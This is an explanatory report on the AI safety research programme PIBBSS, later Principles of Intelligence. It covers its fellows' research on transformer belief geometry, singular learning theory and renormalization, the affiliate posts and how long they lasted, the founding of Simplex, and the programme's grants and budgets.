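Here η is the old belief, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the source emits x while moving from one state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, but it suggests that if a neural network learns to predict such a source well, its activations should contain these beliefs.

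To test this, Shai and his colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from a source with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about three states fit inside a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. For this source, the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale. The team took the 64 activations at the end of the network for every possible input, used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice that best matched the beliefs, and found the fractal in that slice.

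A flexible enough procedure can find almost any pattern in 64 dimensions, so the controls matter. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It persisted when the team fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression collapsed every point to the centre of the triangle.

These controls could not rule out that the network in the first experiment stored only its next prediction. For that source, the predictions for the next symbol have nearly the same geometry as the beliefs, so such a network would look much the same. The second experiment separated beliefs from predictions by using a source that emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. An observer of this source can hold 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for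 the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). The match with distances between next-symbol predictions was much weaker, at 0.31. The network had kept information about the more distant future, even though it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

In the second experiment, the beliefs appeared only when the team combined the activations of all the layers, not in the final layer alone. The theory allows for this because the final layer only has to produce the next prediction and can lose distinctions that don't affect it.

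These are good results for a theory that nobody had designed for neural networks, but they come from tiny networks and artificial sources whose hidden states the researchers knew. Nobody knows the hidden states behind English text. The regression also shows only that a network's activations contain the beliefs, not that the network uses them. To test that, as Levine points out about this kind of method in general, a researcher has to alter the relevant activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

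This transfer worked partly because the theory specifies the beliefs exactly, and a researcher can look for them in a list of activations with a procedure neuroscientists use on brain recordings. Shai also had help with machine learning, the skill that several of the 2022 fellows had lacked. One of his co-authors was Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS, a former research engineer, and PIBBSS told funders that it had significantly improved the experimental side of the work.

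The paper came out as a preprint in May 2024, and PIBBSS's funding appeal listed it as under review for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. According to the appeal, it was also the year's most upvoted research post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which is some evidence of alignment researchers' interest. The paper already lists Simplex, the organisation Shai founded, alongside PIBBSS as one of his affiliations.

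### Geometry and the cost of complexity

Yevgeny Liokumovich, a Toronto geometer, spent his fellowship on singular learning theory, which tries to explain why large networks do well on new data when they have more than enough parameters to memorise their training data. Much of the theory was already geometry, so he could start from his own subject.

A model's loss measures how badly it fits the data. For a model with two parameters, x and y, each between −1 and 1, the textbook loss is shaped like a bowl, such as x² + y², with one best setting at the bottom. If the loss is instead x²y², it is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross, and the usual approximations fail where the two arms meet. Neural networks are more like the second case, because many different settings of their parameters compute the same function.

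Sumio Watanabe proved a formula that covers both cases. In the form used in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), it is:

free energy = n L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, averaged over all its parameter settings. A lower value is better. The symbols on the right are:

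- n, the number of data points;
- L, the average loss per data point at the best setting;
- λ, the learning coefficient, which describes how fast the region of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the standard gets stricter (the region with loss below a small number ε has a size roughly proportional to ε to the power λ);
- m, the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simple case and larger if the size of that region also has a logarithmic factor.

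The bounded term varies between samples but doesn't grow with n. The two middle terms are the complexity penalty. This table compares them for the two losses, using natural logarithms.

| | x² + y² | x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient λ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Multiplicity m | 1 | 2 |
| Area with loss below 0.0001 (whole square = 4) | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| Complexity terms at n = 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Complexity terms at n = 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 4.3 |

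The model with the cross incurs a much smaller penalty because its volume of nearly perfect settings is about 700 times as large at that standard. Levine also gives the average error on new data as approximately λ/n, which at 1,000 data points is about 0.001 for the bowl and 0.0005 for the cross.

Liokumovich worked on the bounded term. Theorists often ignore it because the other terms eventually outgrow it, but logarithmic terms grow slowly. In the textbook case, one part of the bounded term for a two-parameter model is −log 2π, or about −1.8. That is larger in magnitude than the whole complexity penalty of x²y² at 1,000 data points. Ignoring terms of this size when comparing two such models could easily lead to choosing the wrong one.

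PIBBSS reported that he derived these constant terms for singular models and extended the Jeffreys prior to cover those models. A prior weights the possible parameter settings before any data arrive. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to settings where a small change in the parameters makes a large difference to the model's predictions. In the textbook case, this cancels the part of the bounded term that depends on the curvature of the bowl, so that term no longer depends on which setting is best. In a singular model, the standard Jeffreys prior gives zero weight to the settings on the cross, which are the ones that fit, so it needs a replacement.

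The gap between this mathematics and real AI systems is still wide. Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings, while engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which follows a single, noisy path downhill. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts where that path ends.

Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, compared theory with training in simulations of models that had one or two parameters. The two agreed when the training path moved from an ordinary region into a singular one, but seemed to conflict when the path got stuck in a singular region. A more exact formula for the free energy doesn't resolve that conflict.

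PIBBSS posted a recording online of the closing talk in which Liokumovich explains the result, but he does not seem to have published a paper on it, so other mathematicians have no written proof to check.

### The dispute over published results

In its 2022 review, after the first fellowship, PIBBSS said that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress. It named three examples: work on how brains shape their own rewards, a dynamical-systems view of goal-directed behaviour, and a study of how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. A commenter responded to this passage by asking for links.

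The organisers replied that they had written the review for people running similar programmes and had not meant to present the research. They did link to two forum posts by one of the teams working on goal-directed behaviour. Some of the others had submitted manuscripts to academic venues. The rest had various reasons for not publishing:

- some were still working on the project and wanted it to be more mature;
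- some wanted to check whether their results could be misused or were simply wrong;
- some had worked mainly to inform their mentor's research, which might never lead to a public paper.

The organisers also said that they preferred to leave these decisions to fellows and mentors.

These reasons are all plausible, but it is hard to tell unfinished work from work that led nowhere, especially a few months after a programme ends.

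The record has improved since then. A 2022 project on how adaptive motivation could help a system learn throughout its life appeared at the 2024 conference of the Cognitive Science Society. Gabriel Weil, from the 2023 cohort, wrote a paper on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, which Vox covered. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi Xuan, also from that cohort, published work on learning social norms at AAMAS, a multi-agent systems conference. An affiliate project by Corlouer and Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski on lying in language models was accepted for a workshop at another major machine-learning conference. PIBBSS chose these examples for an appeal to funders, so they are presumably among its best.

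The 2024 review is more useful for judging a whole cohort, because it lists every project. All 12 fellows except the journalist Shaun Raviv had a recorded talk, but only four had a link to a written account of their research: a full paper by Magdalena Wache on causality between levels of abstraction, forum posts by Clarke and by Euan McLean, and a work in progress by Mateusz Bagiński. The list dates from about three months after the fellowship, when some of the others were still writing.

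Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcome of their 2024 project for PIBBSS gave it at least 7 out of 10. One described an interpretability paper, which PIBBSS did not name, as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". That sounds like an honest assessment, and it would be a good result for someone new to the field, but the mentor had spent the summer helping with the work.

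## What were the affiliate roles, and how long did they last?

The affiliate programme was PIBBSS's first attempt to support researchers beyond a single summer. In the autumn of 2023, PIBBSS offered $5,000 a month for full-time work, two-thirds more than a fellow had received in 2022, and would consider paying exceptional candidates more. Appointments lasted six months, after which PIBBSS would review whether to extend them to twelve. In exceptional cases it would offer twelve months from the start. It expected to hire between two and six people over the following half-year, with a median guess of four.

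Affiliates had few duties. They had to write a quarterly report on their progress and plans, and attend roughly quarterly research retreats in Europe or the United States. In return, PIBBSS offered a contact person for calls about every two weeks, introductions to other researchers, and help with conference travel, computing power and office space. Affiliates could live anywhere and work part-time or keep a job they already had.

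Fellows could arrive knowing little about AI risk, but affiliates needed a strong understanding of it already, along with a promising line of research and the discipline to pursue it alone. A summer as a fellow was therefore good preparation, and at least one 2023 fellow, Guillaume Corlouer, seems to have become an affiliate afterward.

PIBBSS did not promise applicants more than six months, but it hoped the programme would become a "serious long-term home" for researchers, for a year or more, with the possibility of permanent positions. It said it was approaching the programme "with an experimental lens" and might later scale it up or down, or choose between time-limited and open-ended appointments.

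PIBBSS's examples of success were also ambiguous about how long affiliates would stay. They included publishing good results, opening up a neglected line of research, joining an existing group, founding a new one and winning independent funding. The last three would usually mean leaving PIBBSS. The list was not meant to be complete, but it did not include a permanent job there.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme that matches newcomers with established AI safety mentors, commented on PIBBSS's funding appeal that six months was short for the kind of researcher PIBBSS wanted. MATS calls someone who bridges theory and experiment, and sometimes starts a new line of research, a "connector". Kidd thought the ideal programme for training connectors would last 12 to 24 months, whereas MATS lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. He had funded PIBBSS partly because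 he thought it was better suited than MATS to training connectors. By his estimate, though, a renewed affiliate would only just reach the 12-month minimum, and one who left after six months would fall well short.

### Who held the posts

The first affiliates were due to start between mid-December 2023 and mid-January 2024. There were five by 9 April, when Ammann (2024) advertised for more staff in *PIBBSS is hiring in a variety of roles*. In that notice, PIBBSS (2024) called them "long-term research affiliates", although the programme was about three months old. PIBBSS's funding appeal later that year gives the number as six.

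According to its April notice, PIBBSS was still shifting from general recruitment and training towards research that its own staff found promising. It expected to rebrand to reflect this, which is the closest thing to a public explanation for the later change of name. PIBBSS called the affiliate programme a "Reverse-MATS" because it would bring in established academics from neglected fields, whereas MATS mostly trains people at the start of their careers.

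PIBBSS does not seem to have published a list of affiliates with dates, but part of one can be reconstructed from papers, forum profiles and the funding appeal.

| Affiliate | Background | Evidence of the role | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Shai | Neuroscience | Named PIBBSS on a paper in May 2024; still an affiliate in that year's appeal | Co-founded Simplex |
| Guillaume Corlouer | 2023 fellow | Project in the first cohort, early 2024 | No later post found |
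| Clem von Stengel | Research on agency | An affiliate at some point before the summer of 2024 | Ran the 2024 fellowship, then joined another research group |
| Fernando Rosas | Complex systems | A current affiliate in the 2024 appeal | Kept his university posts |

Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, who worked with Corlouer on lying in language models, may also have been an affiliate. PIBBSS told funders that the two began and finished that project during the first cohort, but did not say whether both were affiliates.

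PIBBSS kept von Stengel for longer than a first term by giving them a different job. Commenting on LessWrong as clem_acs, von Stengel described having been an affiliate, a mentor and then the leader of the 2024 fellowship. The same profile now lists von Stengel's workplace as the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which Ammann had also worked with and some earlier fellows had joined.

In the same comment, von Stengel agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS should explain publicly how it chose applicants and research priorities, and doubted that it did this very well. PIBBSS also does not appear to have reported how many of the first six-month affiliate terms it extended beyond their expected end around July 2024. There is no clear public record of an affiliate receiving a permanent research post.

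### Adam Shai and the founding of Simplex

In its funding appeal, PIBBSS listed Shai, a neuroscientist, among the academics it had helped move into AI safety. As an affiliate, he worked on experiments that found an ideal observer's beliefs inside a small neural network. PIBBSS quoted him as calling this "probably my best research experience so far".

The resulting paper already listed Simplex, the research group Shai founded with Paul Riechers, so he must have been building his own organisation while PIBBSS was supporting him, perhaps for most of his time there. Riechers had a doctorate in theoretical physics and more than 15 papers on the physics of information and related subjects, and he turned down a tenure-track university post to do this work. As far as the record shows, he was not a PIBBSS affiliate, but PIBBSS credited Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a member of its board, with helping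 to bring him into AI safety.

In June 2024 Simplex ran a hackathon with PIBBSS and Apart, another AI safety organisation. Eight teams of one to four people took part. According to Simplex, one team found that networks with too little capacity keep a coarser version of the ideal beliefs, as the theory predicts. Another team found the same kind of structure in recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input one step at a time. A third team tested whether networks use the beliefs they contain, which Shai's first experiments had left open. Simplex gave no numbers for any of these results, and a hackathon project is usually a first attempt.

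Simplex then looked for money to hire two research scientists and two engineers for a year. Its founders said they were "currently rate-limited by just being two people". They proposed three lines of work:

- They would test the theory on larger networks and on more realistic data, including carefully chosen natural language.
- They would use artificial data, where the right answer is known, to check whether other interpretability tools find it. Sparse autoencoders were the main example.
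- They would try to give precise definitions of abilities such as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

The founders acknowledged three ways the plan might fail. Computational mechanics most naturally describes perfect prediction, and real language models do not predict perfectly. Some of what matters in a model may also come from details of its design that the theory mostly leaves out. The method would also have to work on models vastly larger than the ones they had studied.

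Simplex's first funding came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and from commitments of about $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. PrincInt lists both among its own funders. An affiliate who succeeded as PIBBSS had hoped could therefore end up competing with it for the same grants.

That doesn't seem to have hurt Simplex for long. Filan (2024) was still introducing it as a new organisation in late September 2024, in *36*, an episode of his podcast on AI safety research. By August 2025 it had the support of Astera, a foundation that funds scientific research, according to Mahalingam (2025) in *Understanding intelligence*, published on Astera's own site. Astera now calls Simplex its "largest effort" in making AI safer through a better understanding of intelligence. Simplex may have become more than a grantee, because Astera's staff page *Paul Riechers* lists him as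 co-lead of Simplex within Obelisk, one of Astera's research programmes.

Shai's work has also continued. Simplex lists the first paper as a NeurIPS publication. A later paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, is about how a transformer's design limits the way it can update its beliefs. Shai and Riechers also supervise newcomers, but through MATS, which lists Shai as research lead at Simplex.

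He was probably an affiliate for between six months and a year, though neither he nor PIBBSS has published exact dates. The research programme he started then outgrew PIBBSS, which had paid for its first experiments. PIBBSS had named this as one of the outcomes at the launch, and when it advertised for affiliates again in 2025, it said it would be very excited to see others do the same.

### Fernando Rosas, who kept his other jobs

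Rosas was a more established scientist than Shai when he joined PIBBSS, and he had less reason to leave his existing work. He studies systems that behave differently at different scales. According to PIBBSS, he had published more than 125 peer-reviewed articles, including some in *Nature Physics* and *Nature Neuroscience*. He was a lecturer in informatics at the University of Sussex and held research fellowships at Imperial College London and Oxford.

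He had found AI unappealing from the outside. In a testimonial for PIBBSS's funders, he recalled seeing only "groups of engineers trying to brute-force bigger and faster models" and vague discussions of policy, and he had no idea how to start on the questions that interested him. He said this changed after a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024, possibly the five-day workshop PIBBSS organised that month for researchers in AI safety and the physics of information. By that summer he was an affiliate, and PIBBSS told funders that it was helping him "transition into the field".

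He probably never intended to change jobs. The programme explicitly allowed people to stay in their current research positions, and in February 2026 he was still at all three universities. He listed only those affiliations on a paper about applying renormalization to AI safety, although half of its twelve authors listed Principles of Intelligence. He had probably stopped being an affiliate by then, though a part-time affiliate might also have listed only his universities.

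But he was still working with PIBBSS's researchers nearly two years after the retreat. The arrangement probably suited both sides, since Rosas didn't have to give up a permanent lectureship for a six-month contract, and PIBBSS got help from a scientist it could not easily have hired full-time. His career never depended on PIBBSS, though, so it is harder to say that PIBBSS "kept" him.

### The researchers who chose the directions

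PIBBSS hired three other people in the summer of 2024 for a different purpose. Dmitry Vaintrob, Lauren Greenspan and Eric Winsor were to set the technical directions of the affiliate programme and begin looking for people to fill it. None of them was an affiliate at that point. All three already worked on interpretability:

- Vaintrob was a mathematician with a doctorate from MIT, and had held a visiting assistant professorship at Berkeley.
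- Greenspan had a doctorate in high-energy physics from the University of Porto and had been a postdoctoral researcher at New York University.
- Winsor had studied mathematics and computer science, and had been a research engineer at Conjecture, the AI safety company where Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, had also worked.

Their work was called "horizon scanning". PIBBSS's staff would look for a body of ideas outside AI safety, explain it to people in the field, narrow it to a few useful problems and then recruit specialists to work on them. The staff chose renormalization. *Opportunity Space* (Greenspan, 2025), published on 31 March 2025, set out the idea, which Greenspan had developed with Vaintrob and Teixeira. It refers readers to PIBBSS's *Renormalization Roadmap* for a more detailed plan.

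The next affiliates were to join this plan, whereas the first had mostly brought their own. In April 2025, PIBBSS's *Call for Collaboration* offered between $5,000 and $10,000 a month for a few months to a year. PIBBSS sought experienced AI safety researchers or specialists in quantum field theory, statistical mechanics, condensed-matter physics or information theory. Applicants had to propose a project within one of two programmes, one on finding the features in a network without being told what to look for, and the other on comparing different notions of scale in small, simple models.

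Affiliates would also meet with Greenspan or Vaintrob and others at least once a week, up from a call every two weeks under the original terms. PIBBSS declined to support proposals that put progress in physics ahead of AI safety. It also wanted people committed to staying in AI safety after their project ended, which suggests it expected many of them to continue that work elsewhere.

This arrangement was more controlled and probably better for a physicist new to AI, who would get colleagues, a reading group and a problem to start from. But a biologist or an economist with an unusual idea could no longer expect to fit in. This partly supports Kidd's worry that PIBBSS was giving up "weird ideas", although renormalization is not a mainstream approach to AI safety.

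### What renormalization is meant to do

Renormalization lets physicists describe a system at large scales without tracking all its small parts. In one form of it, they first average over the finest details, which is called coarse-graining, and then adjust the remaining description so that it still gives the right large-scale measurements. Repeating these two steps shows how the strength of each interaction changes with scale.

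A textbook example is a long row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, where a number K measures how strongly neighbours tend to agree. Averaging over every second magnet leaves half as many, and these behave as though they interacted with a new strength K′:

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as K grows from 0. If K starts at 1, three rounds reduce it to about 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. At large enough scales, the magnets hardly seem to affect each other. Physicists call an interaction irrelevant if it shrinks in this way and relevant if it grows, so they can use the theory to work out what they can safely ignore.

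Interpretability researchers would like a similar guarantee. An auditor might describe a language model with a few thousand features and leave out the rest. The audit is of little use if the missing details could combine to produce dangerous behaviour. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using renormalization to find out when these details can be ignored, or at least to detect when they can't.

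Their argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of coarse-graining. They call the first implicit renormalization, which networks already do during training and use. Their clearest example is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, settling the overall composition first and the textures later. Explicit renormalization is what a researcher does to the network afterwards with an interpretability tool. For example, a small sparse autoencoder might find a single feature for "scientist", while a larger one finds separate features for Einstein and Turing. A good tool would divide the network at scales the network uses.

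Matthew Clarke had found a related problem as a fellow in 2024: clusters of features became smaller and rarer in larger autoencoders. Without a theory of scale, researchers have no principled way to decide which size of autoencoder gives the right picture.

Greenspan and colleagues discuss serious obstacles to applying renormalization to neural networks. In physics, the scale is usually distance or energy. A neural network has several possible scales, including the length of the text it has read and the amount of noise in an image, and nobody knows how they are related. Physical interactions are also mostly between neighbours, but it is unclear what makes two parts of a network neighbours. A poor choice could make the simplified description harder to understand than the original. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that neural networks are strictly renormalizable.

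They also acknowledge that much less work exists on explicit renormalization, the kind that would be directly useful for safety. Their paper proposes research and reviews work by others, but does not present a finished tool. That is a modest result for a team that began setting directions in the summer of 2024, though it is hard to say how long it should take to turn a theory of magnets and particles into a way of auditing language models. Shai's starting problem was easier because his theory already predicted exactly what to look for.

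### What became of the team

The summer appointments of 2024 lasted longer than most of the affiliate posts that can be dated. Greenspan and Vaintrob were still at Principles of Intelligence in February 2026, at least a year and a half after they joined. So were Teixeira and three people PIBBSS had not mentioned in its 2024 appeal, Aryeh Brill, Jennifer Lin and Andrew Mack. These three may have been affiliates hired through the renormalization call or staff, and their shared affiliation on the paper doesn't show which.

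Winsor was not an author of the 2026 paper, and PIBBSS named only Greenspan and Vaintrob as programme leaders in April 2025. He had probably left by then, but there seems to be no public announcement of his departure or of where he went.

The paper's other six authors worked at universities and research institutes, including Queen Mary University of London, Utrecht University and the Perimeter Institute in Canada. One was David Berman, a theoretical physicist at Queen Mary whose work PIBBSS had apparently cited in its call for collaborators. So the in-house team drew other physicists into the project, though most of them did not move to AI safety organisations.

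By spring 2026 PIBBSS had a research division called Ambitious Mech Interp. "Mech interp" is short for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain in detail how trained networks compute their outputs. PIBBSS advertised for engineers and scientists to help the division finish papers for NeurIPS. The papers' subjects included new ways of taking networks apart, using interpretability during training and designing networks that are easier to understand. The first subject overlaps with the renormalization programme, but PIBBSS didn't mention renormalization in the notice. It isn't clear whether the division replaced the renormalization team or absorbed it.

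These contracts were temporary and may have lasted only a couple of months, since NeurIPS submissions usually close in May. The same notice advertised full-time posts for people "looking to permanently work for us", and people who did excellent work on the temporary contracts would be considered for them. This is the clearest offer of a lasting research job that PIBBSS has made, but it came more than two years after the first affiliates started. It was also for researchers who could already build interpretability tools, so an evolutionary biologist would have had little chance of being hired.

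### Joint posts with Iliad and the Fields Institute

Principles of Intelligence has also funded or run some posts jointly with other organisations. It created the six-week residency in London with Iliad, which trains mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists in alignment research. Iliad's *Announcing*, a notice from early 2026, describes the residency as a pilot and introduces two programmes to replace it. The Iliad Intensive is a month of teaching, held in April, June and August. The Iliad Fellowship, which Principles of Intelligence helps to run, gives researchers three months with a mentor, from June to August 2026.

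The partners in effect more than doubled the length of the research post. Anyone who had already applied for the June residency automatically became a candidate for the fellowship. Applicants needed roughly the ability of a doctoral student in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but not the degree. Principles of Intelligence also looked for one research manager to run both this fellowship and its own in the summer of 2026. Neither organisation appears to have published the names of the first Iliad fellows.

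The longest fixed-term jobs are the two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute in Toronto, which pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. The subjects Principles of Intelligence listed include mean field theory, renormalization, tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and the geometry of a network's loss landscape. Mentors would come from Principles of Intelligence, the Vector Institute, which specialises in AI, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society.

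Applications closed on 31 January 2026. There seems to be no public announcement of who was appointed, or whether anyone was. Yevgeny Liokumovich, the Toronto professor who was a fellow in 2024, specialises in geometry and hoped to guide his own students and postdocs towards this kind of work. The posts would suit that plan well, although the advertisement doesn't mention him.

### The posts compared

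The affiliate role changed over time. In an undated copy of PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* page, the salary is $6,000 to $10,000 a month for 6 to 12 months. Applicants no longer need previous experience in AI safety if they understand the problem their expertise could solve. The organisation still hopes to provide a long-term home and permanent positions, but it was "not actively enrolling new affiliates" when it published the page. The programme had not ended completely by spring 2026, since the fellowship's next director was to supervise "a global cohort of fellows and affiliates".

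The table shows each full-time rate as a yearly figure in US dollars, except for the Canadian posts. People on short appointments receive less than these amounts.

| Post | Length | Pay at a yearly rate | Run or paid by | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, London 2026 | 3 months | $48,000, plus housing support | Principles of Intelligence | None stated |
| Affiliate, 2023 terms | 6 months | $60,000, or more in exceptional cases | PIBBSS | Review for 12 months |
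| Renormalization affiliate, 2025 | A few months to a year | $60,000 to $120,000 | PIBBSS | None stated |
| Affiliate, later terms | 6 to 12 months | $72,000 to $120,000 | Principles of Intelligence | Review after 6 months |
| Residency with Iliad | 6 weeks | About $52,000 to $130,000 | Principles of Intelligence and Iliad | None stated |
| Iliad Fellowship, 2026 | 3 months | No figure found | Iliad, with Principles of Intelligence | None stated |
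| NeurIPS contract, 2026 | Until the papers were ready | No figure found | Principles of Intelligence | Possible full-time job |
| Full-time researcher or engineer, 2026 | Open-ended | No figure found | Principles of Intelligence | Not applicable |
| Fields Institute postdoc | 2 years | 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars | Fields Institute, jointly with Principles of Intelligence | None stated |

PIBBSS raised affiliates' pay but kept the standard first term at six months. The lowest salary rose by a fifth, and the highest advertised salary rose to twice the original rate. An affiliate on a six-month term has to start looking for the next job almost as soon as the research is under way.

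Postdocs at the Fields Institute may earn less than affiliates, since their salary is worth roughly US$50,000 to US$65,000 at about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar. But they get two years of security in an academic institution, with an experienced mathematician to guide them. A scientist who hopes to return to a university would probably prefer that to a higher salary for six months.

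## Could PIBBSS afford to keep the people it recruited?

PIBBSS's first known funder worried that its recruits might not stay in AI safety. In the second half of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects meant to reduce catastrophic risks, gave $305,000 for the first fellowship, about a seventh of what it paid out in that round. In the fund's report on the round, *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues wrote that the strong list of mentors had persuaded them. Their main reservation was that people without much background in AI safety "might not stick around" to do good work afterwards. They funded the fellowship partly to find out how well the field could retain such people.

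The report treats retention mostly as a question about the recruits. But scientists who want to stay also need a salary, and the grant paid for a summer programme.

### The grants, year by year

Most of the known money since then has also been for the fellowship. The table lists the grants whose amounts are public.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $305,000 | First fellowship |
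| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 | Summer fellowship |
| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $186,000 | General support |
| By September 2024 | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | $25,000 | The Manifund appeal |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,686,290 | Summer fellowship |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20,000, plus up to $994,000 in matching funds | General support |
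| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $82,000, plus up to $482,000 in matching funds | General support |

The list is incomplete. PIBBSS thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute and a cooperative AI fund for supporting the 2024 fellowship, but the amounts do not seem to be public.

In a quick search, Austin Chen of Manifund, a site where charitable projects ask for donations, found about $240,000 for PIBBSS from Open Philanthropy and $186,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2023. The funders' own pages confirm these figures. Open Philanthropy restricted its grant to the fellowship. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) gave unrestricted support, but $186,000 would not have covered the first affiliates. By PIBBSS's own estimate, five of them would have cost about $250,000 for six months, so it must have had other money too.

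The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) does not list PIBBSS, and it is unclear whether PIBBSS applied. In the same round, the fund recommended $639,000 for MATS and $74,000 for Adam Shai's group, Simplex.

PIBBSS received much more money in 2025. The largest part was three grants from Open Philanthropy, listed in *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving. Together the grants were about seven times the size of the 2023 grant, and their stated purpose was again a summer fellowship for academics. At PIBBSS's estimate of $30,000 per extra fellow, they would pay for about 56 people, or nearly three cohorts of 20. Good Ventures doesn't say how many years the grants cover.

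The other large sum was mostly conditional. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, of which $994,000 was a matching pledge. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, would give PIBBSS one dollar for every dollar it raised elsewhere by 30 June 2026, up to that amount. Applicants could choose to take some or all of their money in this form, and those who did got a boost in the fund's calculations. PIBBSS may therefore have accepted more risk in return for a larger possible grant. There seems to be no public record of how much it claimed.

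Of the $1,014,000 the fund recommended in 2025, $1,002,000 came from a panel of three evaluators called the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the six evaluators on the main panel. The fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, which suits an unusual organisation like PIBBSS but makes its income hard to predict. In four successive annual rounds, the fund recommended $186,000, nothing, $1,014,000 and $564,000.

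By 2026 Principles of Intelligence was also receiving grants for other projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists it as the receiving charity for Iliad, the Agent Foundations Field Network and *The Alignment Journal*, with a combined $552,000, almost as much as the $564,000 for its own general support. Someone adding up everything paid to the charity could easily overestimate what it had for its own researchers.

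### What PIBBSS asked for

PIBBSS set out three budgets in its Manifund appeal. The text mixes passages from different dates, but the budgets probably date from the summer or early autumn of 2024, because they include hiring someone to run the next fellowship "as was done this year", and PIBBSS first did that in 2024. The unit costs carry no date and probably come from the same period:

- $20,000 for a month of runway (the time an organisation can keep going on the money it has), or for a month of searching for new research directions;
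- $30,000 for one more fellow for three months;
- $50,000 for an affiliate for six months.

PIBBSS warned that these figures were approximate and might be too high, but they give a rough idea of where the money would go. The last column below is the total minus $20,000 a month for basic operations and $30,000 for each fellow.

| Budget | Period | Technical staff | Fellows | Average per month | Remainder |
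|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare bones, $1.2 million | 12 months | 4 | 10 | $100,000 | $660,000 |
| Main request, $3 million | 18 months | 7 | 20 | $167,000 | $2,040,000 |
| Upper bound, $5.1 million | 24 months | 8 | 40 | $212,500 | $3,420,000 |

The remainder is more than half of the smallest budget and about two-thirds of the others. It has to cover the technical staff, along with reading groups and, in the two larger budgets, a fellowship lead. Employing researchers was clearly a bigger expense in the plan than the fellowship.

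The public grants from 2021 to 2024 total $755,000, less than PIBBSS said it needed for one year on a minimal budget. The missing amounts would raise that total, perhaps by a lot. But PIBBSS also ran three fellowships and started its affiliate programme in those four years, so it can't have had much left over for long contracts.

### The cost of an affiliate

An affiliate on the original terms received $5,000 a month for six months, or $30,000, which is 60% of the estimated $50,000 cost. PIBBSS didn't itemise the other $20,000, which presumably paid for retreats and other support. A fellow on $3,000 a month received $9,000 over three months, only 30% of the estimated $30,000 cost, because the fellowship also covers expenses such as accommodation and events.

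An affiliate therefore cost about $8,300 per month of research, and a fellow cost $10,000. Affiliates also needed no introduction to the field. On these figures, a donor who only wanted more research done should have preferred affiliates.

As of January 2025, PIBBSS nevertheless said it would use small unrestricted donations to add fellows before affiliates or other technical staff. It called this the most efficient use of extra money but gave no reasons. One possible reason is that $100,000 pays for three new people to try AI safety for a summer, or for one person to continue for a year. If most projects fail and a few matter a great deal, it may be better to try more people. Adding a fellow also creates no expectation of further support.

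The statement covered only marginal donations, and donors could still choose to fund affiliates. Three months later PIBBSS was advertising affiliate positions that paid up to $10,000 a month. At that rate, six months of salary alone would be $60,000, so the $50,000 estimate no longer applied to the best-paid researchers.

### Less than a year of money

Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on the admissions team, wrote on the Manifund page that, as far as he knew, PIBBSS usually had less than a year of runway "despite running a long-term hits-based strat", meaning that it made bets that might take years to succeed. His comment probably dates from early 2026, when the matching offer was open. He was not on the staff and gave no financial accounts, but public grant records fit what he said.

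PIBBSS also cut the fellowship's closing retreat in 2024 to save money, and at the end of that year it said it would open applications for 2025 only once it had confirmed funding. Good Ventures dates Open Philanthropy's grants to April 2025, more than two months after applications closed, although PIBBSS may have heard the decision earlier.

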